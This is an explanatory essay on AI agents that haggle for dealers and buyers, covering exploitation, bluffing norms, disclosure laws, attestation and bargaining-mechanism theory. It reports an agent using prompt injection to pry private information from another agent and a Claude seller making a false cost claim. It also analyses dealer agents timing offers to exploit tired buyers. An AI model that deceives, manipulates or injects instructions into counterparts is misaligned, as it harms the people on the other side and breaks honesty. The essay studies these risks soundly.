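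Wertheimer does not conclude that the law should ban every such sale, since a ban could leave the buyer with no car. The benchmark can also be hard to establish for an eight-year-old car with its own dents and history. If comparable cars sold for $9,000, a buyer who paid that would gain nothing but would have no complaint of exploitation. Still, under this standard there is a danger specific to forecasting, because an agent with a forecast can pick out stranded buyers and charge them more, while a dealer with one posted price charges everyone the same.

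### The case that prediction is ordinary skill

The best defence of the dealer is that its agent does what good salespeople have always done. They notice that a customer arrived by taxi and keeps looking at the blue car, and nobody expects them to ignore this when they quote a price. The customer is also trying to guess what the salesperson will do.

*Mistake, Disclosure, Information, and the Law of Contracts* (Kronman, 1978) gave an economic reason for letting people profit from what they know. The central case is *Laidlaw v. Organ*. Early on 19 February 1815, a New Orleans merchant named Organ learned that Britain and the United States had signed a peace treaty, which would end the naval blockade of the city. Before the news was public, he bought 111 barrels of tobacco from the firm Laidlaw. The price then rose by 30 to 50 percent. The Supreme Court sent the case back for a new trial because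 a jury should have considered whether Organ had misled the seller. But Chief Justice Marshall wrote that a buyer had no duty to volunteer such news.

Kronman distinguishes between information that people acquire deliberately, such as what an analyst learns by studying a company's accounts, and information they acquire by chance, such as a tip overheard on a bus ride they would have paid for anyway. If the law made analysts share their findings with everyone they trade with, analysts would have less reason to do research, and useful news would reach the market later. For example, farmers who don't know that tobacco has become more valuable may plant peanuts instead. Letting the informed party stay silent therefore works like a property right in the information. In one of Kronman's examples, the mining company Texas Gulf Sulphur ran costly aerial surveys, found signs of a huge mineral deposit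 in Ontario, and bought options on the mineral rights to nearby land.

Kronman counts the cost of learning a skill as part of the cost of the information, so the argument covers a salesperson's years of practice. It also seems to cover a dealer that pays for a forecasting model. But the right only protects silence, so a party may decline to answer a question but commits fraud if it lies. If a buyer asks whether the dealer's agent has estimated the buyer's limit, the agent could refuse to answer but could not falsely say no.

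### How far the replies reach

One reply is that the forecast is about the buyer, not the car. News about tobacco or minerals changes what people grow and where they dig, but learning that a buyer would pay $9,000 instead of $8,000 changes only who ends up with $1,000. Kronman himself notes, citing the economist Jack Hirshleifer, that such price news would not affect the use of resources if people only traded goods and never produced any. *Mistake in Contract*, a conference paper, describes a narrower rule that protects information only if it is both productive and deliberately acquired. If a dealer spends $200 on a forecast that raises the price by $1,000, the dealer gains $800, but the two sides together lose $200.

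But some forecasts are productive. In the earlier example, an agent that knew which half of the range each buyer was in sold cars to 75% of buyers instead of 50%, and an agent that knew a buyer cared about speed could offer a better delivery date. So this reply defeats Kronman's argument only when the dealer uses the forecast to charge more in a sale that would have happened anyway.

A buyer may also object that the forecast rests on their own data. This objection is serious if they handed the data over for another purpose, such as a loan application or a repair. Kronman's distinction supports the buyer, because a dealer that collects records through business it would have done anyway has acquired them much as the bus passenger acquired the tip, however much it later spent on a model. But when a dealer meets a buyer for the first time, most of its data come from other people's negotiations,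 and this buyer has no special claim to those data. The buyer also can't easily object to the agent learning from what they say during the talks, since everyone who haggles does that.

A customer who dislikes having a salesperson predict their moves can try another dealership, but every dealership in town may use the same software. If predicting one buyer's moves is fair, doing the same with a million buyers doesn't make each sale unfair, but the total effect can be large. In Dubé and Misra's estimates for ZipRecruiter, personalised prices without a cap cut customers' total gain by a quarter. Scale is therefore a better argument for regulation than for calling any particular sale unfair.

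The most convincing reply is that the buyer can't forecast the dealer's moves in return. An accurate forecast reveals the buyer's limit and leaves the dealer's hidden, whereas a buyer can counter a dealer's ordinary expertise by hiring a mechanic. In *Anthropic's AI Debate Exposes Consumer Rights Blind Spot* (Kern, 2026), Zach Shefska, who runs the car-buying service CarEdge, says that a dealership negotiates every day while the average consumer buys a car only occasionally. Shefska sells help with this problem, but his observation is right.

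This reply is much weaker if the buyer has an equally good agent and the dealer will negotiate with it. Dealers may not want to, but Shefska argues that a dealer who would give a person a written price should need a compelling reason to withhold it from that person's authorised agent. Even with such an agent, the buyer may be easier to predict than the dealer, because the dealer has records of many buyers, while the agent may have few records of this dealer's lowest prices.

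### From predicting to manipulating

Two agents can use the same forecast differently. Suppose one learns that the buyer cares about speed and offers delivery today for $7,750. The buyer can compare this offer with the alternatives and decide. Even if the agent uses the forecast to ask for $8,900, the buyer can see that the price is high and refuse. The price may be exploitative, but the agent hasn't interfered with the buyer's judgement.

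On one common account, manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's judgement instead of engaging it. Suppose the second agent predicts that the buyer will be tired by ten in the evening, stretches out the talks until then, and announces that its offer of $8,400 expires at midnight. The deadline is useful information if the dealer really will sell the car to someone else in the morning, and a lie if the agent made it up. The case is harder to judge if the deadline is real but the dealer chose midnight only because tired people agree to more.

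An agent could also target a weakness that has little to do with the car. It might learn that a buyer hates to seem poor and remark that most customers in their position find $8,400 affordable. AI agents have weaknesses too. Colliander (2026) reports in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, an article in the Swedish business paper *Realtid*, that one agent in Vaccaro's competition between AI negotiators used prompt injection to try to make its counterpart reveal private information. Prompt injection means slipping instructions into a message in the hope that the other model will obey them.

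Some tactics would stop working if the other side knew about them, yet are not manipulative. A buyer who learned that the agent was asking for $8,900 because it expected them to pay that much might well walk out in anger, but a high price is not in itself a trick. A rule that calls every such tactic manipulative is therefore too broad, although it correctly covers the remark about affordability.

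A better test would compare the agent's forecast for tonight with its forecast for the same buyer after a night's sleep. If the chance of acceptance at $8,400 is 70% tonight and 40% tomorrow, the agent has something to gain from keeping the buyer up. The gap alone doesn't prove manipulation. A buyer whose old car died this morning has a good reason to accept tonight, and in that case the worry is exploitation instead. But if the buyer's needs will be the same tomorrow, the agent is probably relying on the buyer's tiredness.

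One advantage of this test is that it doesn't depend on what the agent intended. Training that rewards an agent for its share of the surplus can teach it to send its final offer at ten in the evening, even if nobody chose that tactic. The dealer's managers could then truthfully say they never told it to exploit tired customers, but they would still be responsible for a system that does, particularly if their own records showed the pattern.

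### Bluffing when one side can see through it

Many negotiators think some false statements are acceptable. Carr (1968), in *Is Business Bluffing Ethical?*, compared business to poker, where players may bluff but may not mark the cards. On this view, a bluff is not an ordinary lie, because everyone knows the others may be bluffing.

In *On the Ethics of Deception in Negotiation*, Strudler (1995) defended a narrower practice, deception about one's reservation value, without relying on the customs of a game. Two people who don't trust each other can't safely announce their limits, since whoever is honest first may get the worse price. Exaggerated claims let them signal how far they might move and approach a deal at less risk. If this is right, both sides can benefit when each misleads the other a little.

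American lawyers follow a similar convention. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 4.1, as quoted in PLI's *Misrepresenting the Client’s “Bottom Line”*, forbids a lawyer to knowingly "make a false statement of material fact or law to a third person". But the official comment says that negotiators ordinarily don't take estimates of price or value, or a party's intentions about an acceptable settlement, as statements of material fact. Todd writes in an ethics column for the District of Columbia Bar that the local version of the rule "permits a degree of guile".

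A lawyer can therefore say that a client won't pay more than $7,500 for a car when the client would pay $9,000. But the lawyer can't falsely claim that another dealer has offered the same car for $7,500, because that is a claim of fact that could change the price. The Law for Lawyers Today's *Must lawyers always tell the truth even when negotiating settlement agreements* (2024) gives an example from an ethics committee, which held that a lawyer could not misstate a cost that the lawyer knew was only $20 per employee. States word the rule differently. The Minnesota Rules of Professional Conduct leave out the word "material" and bar any knowingly false statement of fact.

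These defences become weaker when only one side can detect a bluff. Suppose the buyer falsely says their limit is $7,500, and the dealer's agent falsely says it can't go below $8,600. If neither side can read the other, each will discount what it hears, and they may settle somewhere in between. If the agent knows the buyer would pay $9,000, it can ignore the buyer's bluff, while the buyer still has to guess whether the agent is bluffing. In Carr's poker game, this would be like one player seeing the other's cards.

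Strudler's argument doesn't excuse the agent either. It depends on honesty being risky for both sides, and most of that risk now falls on the buyer. The dealer still has a reason to hide its limit of $6,000, but it can do that by saying nothing. Silence no longer protects the buyer, because the agent has already forecast the buyer's limit. So there is a good case for letting only the predicted side keep the traditional freedom to bluff.

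The dealer could argue that buyers expect sellers to bluff and know to be skeptical. That is reasonable when a salesperson calls $8,600 a rock-bottom price, but the argument is weaker when software makes the claim. In the experiments with imagined purchases, consumers adjusted their counteroffers less because they thought an algorithm's offers were better informed. The convention behind Rule 4.1 depends on how people ordinarily understand a statement, and they may understand an AI's statements differently.

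Current agents still miss many bluffs, though. In the prisoner's dilemma experiment by Zhang and colleagues, models tended to predict that people would keep their promises unless the models also had a record of those people's past actions. The one-sided case will therefore probably arise first with repeat customers, such as a firm that renews the same supply contract every year. In *Game Over*, Eidenmüller (2024) expects AI to end negotiation processes as we know them. If so, the conventions about bluffing may not last either.

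### Anthropic asks the lawyers

Anthropic has begun consulting law firms about this conflict of duties, according to two people familiar with the company's thinking who spoke to the *Financial Times*. Colliander summarised the newspaper's report on 19 October 2026. The company is asking how an agent could get the best deal for its user and still respect the need for a reasonable outcome, in uses ranging from haggling over a purchase to negotiating a salary. *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, says that the company is studying "negotiation norms" for dealings between models. Anthropic declined to comment to the *Financial Times*.

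According to the report, Anthropic has explored having users sign a document that confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow, which Colliander compares to a power of attorney. The company is also considering how often an agent should check with its user during the talks, and how wary it should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid". Anthropic hasn't announced any rules, so the report is evidence of what the company is considering, not of how its agents behave.

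A month earlier, Anthropic had tested what happens when some agents look after more than their own users. In *Project Swap* (2026), Claude agents traded books for employees in six offices. Colliander reports that 201 people took part. The researchers told half the agents to be ruthless and the other half to help everyone get a book they liked. The ruthless agents did better by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Upgrading an agent from Anthropic's cheapest model, Haiku, to the more powerful Opus made about six times as much difference. 凤凰网 reports that some cooperative agents knowingly took books their own users had ranked lower so that every agent could bring one home.

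In this experiment, considerate bargaining led to very small losses on average, but users whose agents gave up a preferred book still lost something and might reasonably want a say in that decision. A signed mandate could give them that say. The size of the model effect suggests that asking agents to behave well won't make up for a large difference in ability. Vaccaro told the *Financial Times* that strong models could bring negotiating skill to people who could never afford a representative, but could also widen the gap if the people with the most resources get the best agents.

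Lawyers' norms would give the counterpart only partial protection. The comment to Kansas Courts' *Rule 4.1* requires lawyers to be truthful but usually does not require them to volunteer facts that would help the other side. A dealer's agent that followed this rule could not lie about the car's accident record, but it could overstate the dealer's lowest price and keep quiet about its forecast that the buyer would pay $9,000. A mandate could forbid both, but the dealer, who gains from the forecast, would have to agree to it.

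## What each side should disclose, and what disclosure achieves

Lawyers' norms don't require a dealer's agent to reveal its forecast, so a duty to do so would have to come from a statute, a marketplace's rules or the dealer's own choice. The benefit of disclosure would depend on what the buyer learns and whether they can use it before the talks end.

### What a dealer could reveal

At a minimum, a dealer can disclose that the buyer is talking to an AI. A buyer who knows this can ask an employee to confirm the price before relying on it, which would have helped Giacomelli at BMW Toronto. The buyer may also make a lower opening offer, since people offered GPT-5.4 less than they offered each other. But the buyer still can't tell whether the AI can predict their next move, because a chatbot that reads from a fixed script would come with the same disclosure.

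A dealer can also disclose whom the agent serves. This is obvious on the dealer's own website, but a shopping assistant on a marketplace may seem to work for the buyer while dealers pay for it. A buyer who knew that dealers paid for it would not tell it their limit is $9,000. The Consumer Federation of America's *No Matter How Cute They Look, AI Agents Are Not Your Friends* calls such agents "a dream scenario for surveillance pricing", meaning prices based on personal data, partly because people trust them more.

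Disclosing that the agent forecasts this buyer's moves is more revealing. The buyer can then say less, try another dealer or hold out. In the haggling game based on Chicken, holding out worked only because the buyer knew about the forecast, so this disclosure can change the price even though it contains no figures. Telling buyers that an AI is predicting their moves for the dealer takes one sentence and exposes no trade secret, so dealers have little excuse for leaving it out.

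If the dealer lists the data behind the forecast, the buyer can correct mistakes and object to particular sources. The buyer might accept the agent using their service history but not an old loan application. If the list includes how quickly they reply to messages, they can wait an hour before answering.

Seeing the forecast is of limited use to the buyer. Suppose the agent shows the buyer its estimate that they would pay at most $9,000 and have a 64% chance of accepting $7,500. The buyer can insist that $9,000 is too high, but any buyer with a high estimate would say the same, so the dealer has little reason to believe them. The buyer also can't tell from either figure how low the dealer would go. The stated forecast may not influence the agent's offers much, since overwriting the beliefs of Cui and Lin's agent barely changed its moves.

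The most powerful disclosure is the rule that turns the forecast into an offer. Suppose the agent always asks for the price halfway between the lowest the dealer will accept and the most it predicts the buyer will pay. A buyer who sees the rule, a forecast of $9,000 and a price of $7,500 can work out that the dealer would accept $6,000. Buyers would also learn to refuse early offers to lower the forecast. Few dealers would publish such a rule, but they could let someone check it and confirm that the agent follows it. Such checkable evidence about the data or the rule is called attestation.

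### The same rule on both sides

Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, models what attestation can do when the buyer has an agent too. The sale has five steps:

1. The seller decides what evidence its agent will attach to its offers.
2. Each principal gives its agent a rule. The seller promises to leave the buyer a share η of the item's value, and the buyer demands at least a share σ.
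3. Each agent estimates the value from its own data. The seller's agent arrives at mₛ and the buyer's agent at m_b.
4. The seller's agent names a price. The buyer's agent accepts, refuses or pays for more evidence.
5. The record of the offer affects later dealings between the two sides.

The seller's rule gives a price of (1 − η) × mₛ, and the buyer's agent will pay at most (1 − σ) × m_b. They can trade only if

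(1 − η) × mₛ ≤ (1 − σ) × m_b

This formula leaves out the seller's costs, so for the car we measure both estimates as amounts above the dealer's $6,000 and assume both agents know that figure. Each agent must split the gain evenly, which makes η and σ both one half. The dealer's agent thinks the car is worth $9,200 to the buyer, a gain of $3,200, so it asks for $7,600. The buyer's agent thinks the car is worth $8,600, a gain of $2,600, so it will pay at most $7,300. The sale falls through although both agents follow the same fair rule and any price between $6,000 and $8,600 would have suited both sides, even on the buyer's agent's estimate.

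Equal rules block a sale whenever the seller's estimate is higher than the buyer's, which happens half the time if either estimate is equally likely to be higher. To accept $7,600, the buyer's agent would need permission to settle for 38% of its expected gain.

### Proving the data, proving the rule

Suppose the dealer's estimate is higher because its workshop records show that the buyer's old car needs a $600 repair within weeks. If the dealer proves it has these records, the buyer's agent has good reason to raise its own estimate from $8,600 to $9,200. The agent will then pay up to $7,600, and the sale goes through. Xie stresses that such evidence proves what data the seller has, not what the item is worth; in this case, the mechanic may have been wrong about the repair.

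Proof that the promised rule produced the price can remove suspicion, though it doesn't change anybody's estimate. Suppose the dealer's agent had estimated $8,400 and asked for $7,200, which is below the buyer's maximum of $7,300. The buyer's agent can't tell whether $7,200 is an even split or the most the dealer thought it could get. In Xie's model, a buyer loses something by buying from a seller that breaks its promises, because doing so can damage later dealings. If the buyer's agent deducts $200 for this risk, it won't pay more than $7,100. Proof that the dealer followed the rule makes the deduction unnecessary.

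Neither kind of proof helps if the principals want incompatible shares. If the dealer will leave the buyer only 30% of the gain and the buyer insists on half, their agents can't agree even with identical estimates.

Proof that an agent followed its rule is also weak without proof of the data it used. A dealer could feed its agent an inflated estimate of $11,000, have it split the difference, and truthfully certify that $8,500 was an even split. Xie's standard for a claim about a current price therefore combines evidence of what the principal authorised, which data the agent used and whether the promised code produced the offer. The model multiplies the coverage of these three checks, so if each covers 90%, together they cover 73%.

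A claim without proof can hurt the side that makes it. In an example from Erdogan and colleagues, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller made a false claim about its cost while bargaining with a GPT-5.1 buyer. The seller then turned down an offer of 26 for an item that had cost it 22.40, and both agents ended up with nothing.

### When proof helps the seller charge more

The workshop records saved a sale in the example above, but they could also just raise the price. Suppose the dealer would have come down to $7,300 to avoid losing the customer. With proof of the records, its agent can hold out for $7,600, and the same buyer pays $300 more for the same car.

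Xie concludes that sellers may supply too much of this kind of evidence, because it earns them money without creating surplus. They may supply too little evidence of restraint, because buyers receive part of the benefit by spending less on checks and turning down fewer good offers. A marketplace that just asks for "verified pricing" could therefore get mostly the first kind. It would do better to require proof of the rule and enough evidence about the data to rule out an inflated estimate.

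Proof can also lead both sides to ask for less. In one numerical example, a seller without proof charges whatever earns the most, and the buyer tells its agent to demand at least 25% of the value. With proof, the seller sticks to a lower price and the buyer demands only 5%. The seller's payoff rises by 29% before the cost of the proof. This result depends on how much a strict demand costs the buyer in set-up and mistaken refusals. Xie sets that cost at 0.223 for an item worth either 1 or 3, and by the paper's figures, the buyer changes its demand only if the cost is between about 0.220 and 0.228. The example therefore shows only that such a shift is possible, and Xie has no data from real sales.

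### What a buyer's own agent gives away

A buyer's instructions to an agent usually include facts that the dealer would like to know. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) measures the loss when the agent leaks them, using the simulated negotiations of SovereignNegotiation-Bench.

The benchmark combines 252 situations, such as a refund, a medical bill or a car purchase, with seven tactics each, making 1,764 scenarios. The agent receives a price it may accept freely, a range in which it must ask first, and a limit it must never cross. It also receives both useful and private facts about its principal. The counterpart is a program with fixed rules for making concessions, so Liu can replay a negotiation with one extra sentence and measure how much that sentence worsens the agent's deal.

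If the agent reveals its principal's limit, the program offers exactly that amount and stays there. If the agent reveals a deadline, a lack of alternatives or eagerness, the program gives up no more than half of the surplus. In the car example, where the best price the buyer could get is $6,000, a buyer whose agent revealed the limit would pay $9,000. A buyer whose agent mentioned the broken-down car would pay at least $7,500. A buyer using the careful rule-based agent, which revealed neither and kept 70% of the surplus, would pay about $6,900.

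Liu measured how much a bargainer loses by revealing its limit, but wrote the loss from revealing a deadline or eagerness into the program's rules. The second loss is therefore an assumption about how a clever opponent would respond.

Two language models were also tested with a sentence stating their limit added to their first message. When they would otherwise have kept the limit secret and closed a deal, the sentence cost them 30% and 32% of the surplus, or $900 to $960 on the car. Over all cases, the average loss was 21% and 12%, because the models often revealed their limit even without the added sentence. Their deal rates also fell by 18 and 11 percentage points.

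Language models often make the mistake of revealing their limit. Liu tested 17 models with public weights, which revealed it in 2% to 80% of negotiations, depending on the model. All but one revealed their limit more often than they broke it. In one case, an internet provider offered a customer a $140 credit. The customer's agent asked for $165 but revealed the customer's minimum by threatening a formal complaint if the provider didn't agree to at least $145. The provider paid $145.

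Counterparts can also ask for private information. When the program used a pretext to request a private fact or the limit, models complied in 2% to 56% of cases. Strict instructions to protect secrets reduced the share of one model's negotiations with a leak from 54% to 35%, but also reduced the share that ended in a deal from 59% to 26%.

These losses are close to a worst case because the program exploits a known limit perfectly, which current language models often fail to do. Liu also tested no leading commercial models and mostly switched off step-by-step reasoning. But the benchmark counts only what an agent states outright, and a dealer's agent could also infer the limit from the pattern of offers.

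Disclosing some information works better than saying nothing. The program improves its offer when the agent shows it relevant evidence, such as a receipt for a refund, and people who negotiated with Johnson and Gratch's program did better when it revealed its priorities. A buyer's agent should mention the preferred delivery date and show a rival's written quote, but keep quiet about the limit, the dead car and how much the buyer likes the blue one. The buyer can also give the agent a ceiling of $7,500 and tell it to ask before going higher, so that it doesn't know the true limit and can't leak it.

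Xie suggests that a buyer could prove a spending cap without revealing how much they value the item. In the car example, the buyer would prove that their agent has no authority to pay more than $7,500. This is a modern form of Schelling's commitment and has the same drawback, which is that the agent can't make a deal if the dealer's minimum is above the cap.

### When disclosure backfires

An experiment in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) suggests that disclosing a conflict of interest can leave the people it warns worse off. Participants estimated the value of a jar of coins with help from an adviser who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others when it was high. When the researchers disclosed that advisers were paid for high estimates, those advisers exaggerated more, and the estimators didn't discount the advice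 enough to make up for it. As a result, the estimators earned less than they did without disclosure, and the advisers earned more.

One explanation is that advisers felt freer to exaggerate once they had given fair warning. Another is that they exaggerated because they expected people to discount their advice. A dealer's agent presumably has no conscience, so the first explanation wouldn't apply to it, but the second would. If buyers who see a notice tend to lower their estimates by $300, training for profit could teach the agent to raise its opening price by $500. A notice could also make buyers more deferential, like the consumers in the experiments with imagined purchases.

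Porat (2024), in *Bargaining with Algorithms*, tested a notice about personalised prices more directly. In each of up to four rounds, participants had $10 and could buy a $10 Walmart gift card. The card cost $7 in the first round, and its price then rose by $1 after each purchase and fell by $1 after each refusal. One in ten participants received the result of one randomly chosen round, so nobody could receive more than one gift card.

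Suppose the card is worth $8.50 to someone who plays all four rounds. If they buy whenever the price is below that, their gains add up to $2.50. If they refuse at $7 and $6 and then buy at $5 and $6, their gains add up to $6. Some participants held out this way, even though nobody had told them how the prices worked. They did so more when Porat disclosed that their purchases could affect later prices.

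Disclosure helped people bargain, but it had a drawback. There was some evidence that participants turned down cards priced below what they thought the cards were worth, and that the notice also made these refusals more common. Participants who could delete their data did so strategically, erasing their purchases and keeping their refusals on record.

A car buyer who refuses several offers in one evening is in a similar position, except that the dealer's agent can learn to give less weight to fake refusals, whereas Porat's algorithm kept cutting the price no matter how many people had learned to exploit it.

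Sellers also have reason to fear price comparisons. Xie cites a field experiment by Anderson and Simester (2010) on customers who had recently paid more for an item that was later discounted. Seeing deeper discounts cut their orders by 14.8% over the next 28 months. A dealer that expects buyers to compare prices may charge them more similar prices or try harder to keep its prices private.

### Laws that require disclosure

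| Law | What the seller must reveal | Does it reach a forecast used in live haggling? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | That the counterpart is an AI | Only if the agent reads emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as the buyer's voice |
| California's bot law | That a bot is a bot, where hiding it is part of deceiving a customer | No |
| EU Consumer Rights Directive | That automated decision-making personalised the price | Probably, if the sale takes place at a distance |
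| New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act | That an algorithm used personal data to set the price | Probably, with each offer |

Article 50 of the EU AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, and an amending law postponed only a few of its duties, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026). Developers must make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. An agent like Quinn would have to identify itself to a customer in Munich, but it could keep its forecast secret. The article also covers emotion recognition, as Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me?* notes. The act defines this to include inferring intentions from biometric data. An agent that listened for hesitation in a buyer's voice would probably have to disclose this, but one that inferred hesitation from typed messages would not.

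California's law, in force since 2019, is narrower. It forbids using a bot online to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to deceive them and bring about a sale. A dealer who clearly labels the bot is not liable. The law covers public websites and apps, so it may not apply to private text messages like the ones Giacomelli exchanged.

Since May 2022, sellers in the EU have had to tell consumers that a price is personalised before they are bound by a contract made at a distance, such as online. This would cover a car that someone haggles for and buys by chat, but not one they sign for at the dealership. The notice doesn't have to include the data, forecast or rule used to set the price. Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Personalised Pricing*, argue that European data-protection law already required sellers to disclose the most controversial kinds of personalised pricing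 and get consent first, but they found no sign that companies did either. People can also ask a company for the data it holds on them, but the company normally has a month to reply, so the answer may come after the sale.

New York's act comes closest to covering live haggling. Since 10 November 2025, most businesses that use personal data to set prices by algorithm have had to display the words "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". The notice must accompany any "statement, display, image, offer, or announcement" of the price, according to Epstein Becker Green's *When Your Data Sets Your Price*. A counteroffer in a chat is an offer, so an agent that names six prices may have to show the notice six times. Melcher, Culp and Jones explain in *Surveillance Pricing Under Scrutiny* that personal data includes anything a business could reasonably link to a consumer or their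 device. That should cover a buyer's earlier messages. It is less clear how the act applies if a salesperson reads the forecast on a screen and names the price in person.

The penalty is $1,000 per violation, and the state doesn't have to prove that anyone suffered harm. But only the attorney general can enforce the act, so buyers can't sue under it, according to BCLP's *New York’s Sweeping Algorithmic Pricing Reforms*. Insurers and some other financial firms are exempt, as Insurance Journal's *New York Law Requiring Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Goes Into Effect* (2025) reports. So a dealer might have to show the notice with a car's price, while an insurer quotes a personalised premium for the same car without one.

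The notice also wouldn't tell buyers whether they were getting a discount to $7,000 or an increase to $9,000, because its wording would be the same for both. One critic quoted by TechSpot warns that shoppers may become wary of offers that would save them money.

The National Retail Federation, a trade group, sued to block the act in July 2025, arguing that it violates the First Amendment by forcing retailers to speak. Judge Jed Rakoff dismissed the case that October (Stempel, Reuters). The federation appealed, and in February 2026 the privacy group EPIC (2026) urged the appeals court to uphold the act. A later ruling may matter more for outright bans. On 29 September 2026, another federal judge blocked a different New York law's limit on rent-setting software, in what the court called a "close call". Devlin (2026), in *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test*, notes that the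 court treated the software's price recommendations as commercial speech, and thinks laws that restrict such recommendations are most at risk. This suggests that a duty to disclose a forecast may be easier to defend than a limit on using it.

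## Bargaining rules that limit what a forecast can earn

A dealer who shows New York's notice can still base the asking price on the forecast. The alternative is to change the rules of the exchange, such as who names a price, in what order, and using which data. If the dealer's agent can only accept or reject a price someone else chose, the dealer gains nothing from knowing the most the buyer would pay. But rules like this also prevent some sales that would have suited both sides, and economists have known since 1983 that some loss of this kind is unavoidable.

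### Four conditions that no rule can meet

Suppose the buyer and the dealer each know their own limit but not the other's. Ideally, a bargaining rule would meet four conditions:

- The car changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the dealer does.
- Each side does best on average by stating its true limit, as long as the other side does too.
- Each side, knowing its own limit, expects to do at least as well by taking part as by staying away.
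- Whatever the buyer pays goes to the dealer, and nobody else puts in money.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved that no rule for one buyer and one seller meets all four conditions. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) states the theorem with the assumptions that the two limits are independent, so neither side's limit is a clue to the other's, and that their possible ranges overlap. Without that overlap, a fixed price could meet all four conditions. For example, a price of $8,000 would do so if every buyer would pay at least that much and every dealer would accept it.

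The honesty condition applies even to haggling, where nobody expects people to state their true limits. If people exaggerate predictably, we can imagine a rule that takes their honest limits and exaggerates for them, with the same results. The theorem therefore covers free-form chat as well as formal auctions.

One scheme gets honest answers by having the buyer pay the dealer's stated limit, $6,000, while the dealer receives the buyer's stated limit, $9,000. Neither can improve its price by lying, because its own statement affects only whether the sale happens. The difficulty is that someone else has to supply the missing $3,000. An entry fee can't raise the money if the buyer's and dealer's possible limits span the same range, because a buyer at the bottom of that range expects no gain and would refuse to pay.

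Markets with many buyers and sellers can avoid this problem with little loss. In a design by McAfee (1992), which the same paper describes, the market drops the least valuable trade if necessary and uses those two traders' bids to set the price for everyone else. In a negotiation between one buyer and one dealer, dropping the least valuable trade would leave no trade at all.

A perfect forecast also gets around the theorem, because the buyer's limit is no longer secret, but it lets the dealer take the whole surplus. The designer of a bargaining rule therefore has to decide how many good deals to give up to protect the buyer's share. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best rule meeting the other three conditions always secures at least half of the possible gains, and that no higher guarantee is possible.

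### A fixed price and an auction

Suppose each side's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, where 0 stands for $6,000 and 1 for $10,000. If every worthwhile sale took place, half of all buyer–dealer pairs would trade, with an average gain of 1/3 per sale. Averaged over all pairs, including those that don't trade, the gain would be 1/6, or about $667.

Suppose a third party fixes the price at 1/2, or $8,000. The buyer and dealer trade only if the buyer's limit is above this price and the dealer's is below it, which is true of a quarter of pairs. In those pairs, the buyer's limit averages 3/4 and the dealer's averages 1/4, so the average gain is 1/2. Averaged over all pairs, the gain is 1/8, which is 75% of the maximum.

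Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983) studied an auction in which a buyer submits a bid and a dealer submits an asking price at the same time. If the bid is at least as high as the asking price, the sale takes place at the midpoint. Otherwise there is no sale. Each side has a reason to shade its figure, since doing so moves the price in its favor.

To find out by how much, suppose a dealer with a limit of c asks for 2c/3 + 1/4. Asking prices then spread evenly from 1/4 upwards. If a buyer with a limit of v raises a bid of b slightly, they win a few more deals, each worth v − b. But they also pay more in every deal they would have won anyway, by half of the increase. These effects balance when

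v − b = (b − 1/4) / 2

which gives a bid of 2v/3 + 1/12. The same calculation for the dealer gives the asking price we started with, so neither side has a reason to change. (The auction has other equilibria, but this is the standard one.)

Under these strategies, the bid reaches the asking price only if v is at least 1/4 above c, so deals worth less than $1,000 never happen. Pairs with a larger gap make up 9/32 of the total, and their average gain is 1/2. The average gain across all pairs is therefore 9/64, or about 84% of the maximum. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that when limits are spread evenly like this, no rule that meets their other three conditions does better.

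A buyer will pay at most $9,000 for a car, and a dealer will accept no less than $6,000. The buyer bids $8,333, the dealer asks for $7,000, and they trade at the midpoint, $7,667. If the dealer's agent foresees the bid, it asks for $8,333 and earns another $667. With the price fixed at $8,000, the same forecast is useless because the dealer can only accept or refuse.

The table shows results averaged over all pairs. In the forecast rows, buyers with limits below $7,000 are assumed to stay out if they don't know about the forecast, because they could never win an ordinary auction.

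| Rule | Share of possible gains | Buyer's gain | Dealer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price of $8,000 | 75% | $250 | $250 |
| Auction, no forecast | 84% | $281 | $281 |
| Auction, dealer foresees the bid, buyer doesn't know | 94% | $219 | $406 |
| Auction, dealer foresees the bid, buyer knows | 75% | $333 | $167 |

If the buyer doesn't know about the forecast, more deals close, but the buyer ends up worse off than with the fixed price. If the buyer does know, the forecast hurts the dealer. The buyer can count on the agent matching any bid above the dealer's limit, so the bid becomes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The best bid is halfway between $6,000 and the buyer's limit, so the buyer in the example bids $7,500 and gets the car at that price. This is Brams's paradox again, and it has the same weakness, since a dealer who can lock in an asking price of $8,900, and prove it, doesn't have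 to match the bid.

The fixed price protects both kinds of buyer, but somebody has to choose it well, because at $9,000 the two sides would secure only 56% of the possible gains. Who chooses the price also matters. If each dealer sets its own without a forecast, the two sides still secure 75% of the gains, but the dealer gains $333 on average and the buyer $167.

### What other rules cost

Sealed offers like those in the auction have an advantage over chat because the dealer's agent can't watch the buyer hesitate, refuse and come back with a little more. Much of what an agent learns about a new customer comes from these reactions. But the agent can still use any records from before the talks, and sealed offers make it harder to find trades on other issues, such as the faster delivery that added $300 to the surplus in an earlier example.

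A neutral mediator who knew both limits could propose the midpoint, $7,500. But if the mediator has to ask for the limits, both sides will misstate them in their own favor, and the result is the same auction. A mediator that forecast both limits from data wouldn't need to ask. It could close nearly every worthwhile deal and split the gains evenly, so this may be the best use of an accurate forecast. It would still make mistakes. For example, if it predicted a limit of $9,000 for a buyer whose limit was $7,400, it would propose $7,500 and lose a sale worth $1,400 to the two sides combined. It would also need data on dealers' lowest prices, which dealers guard closely, and its neutrality would be doubtful if dealers paid for it.

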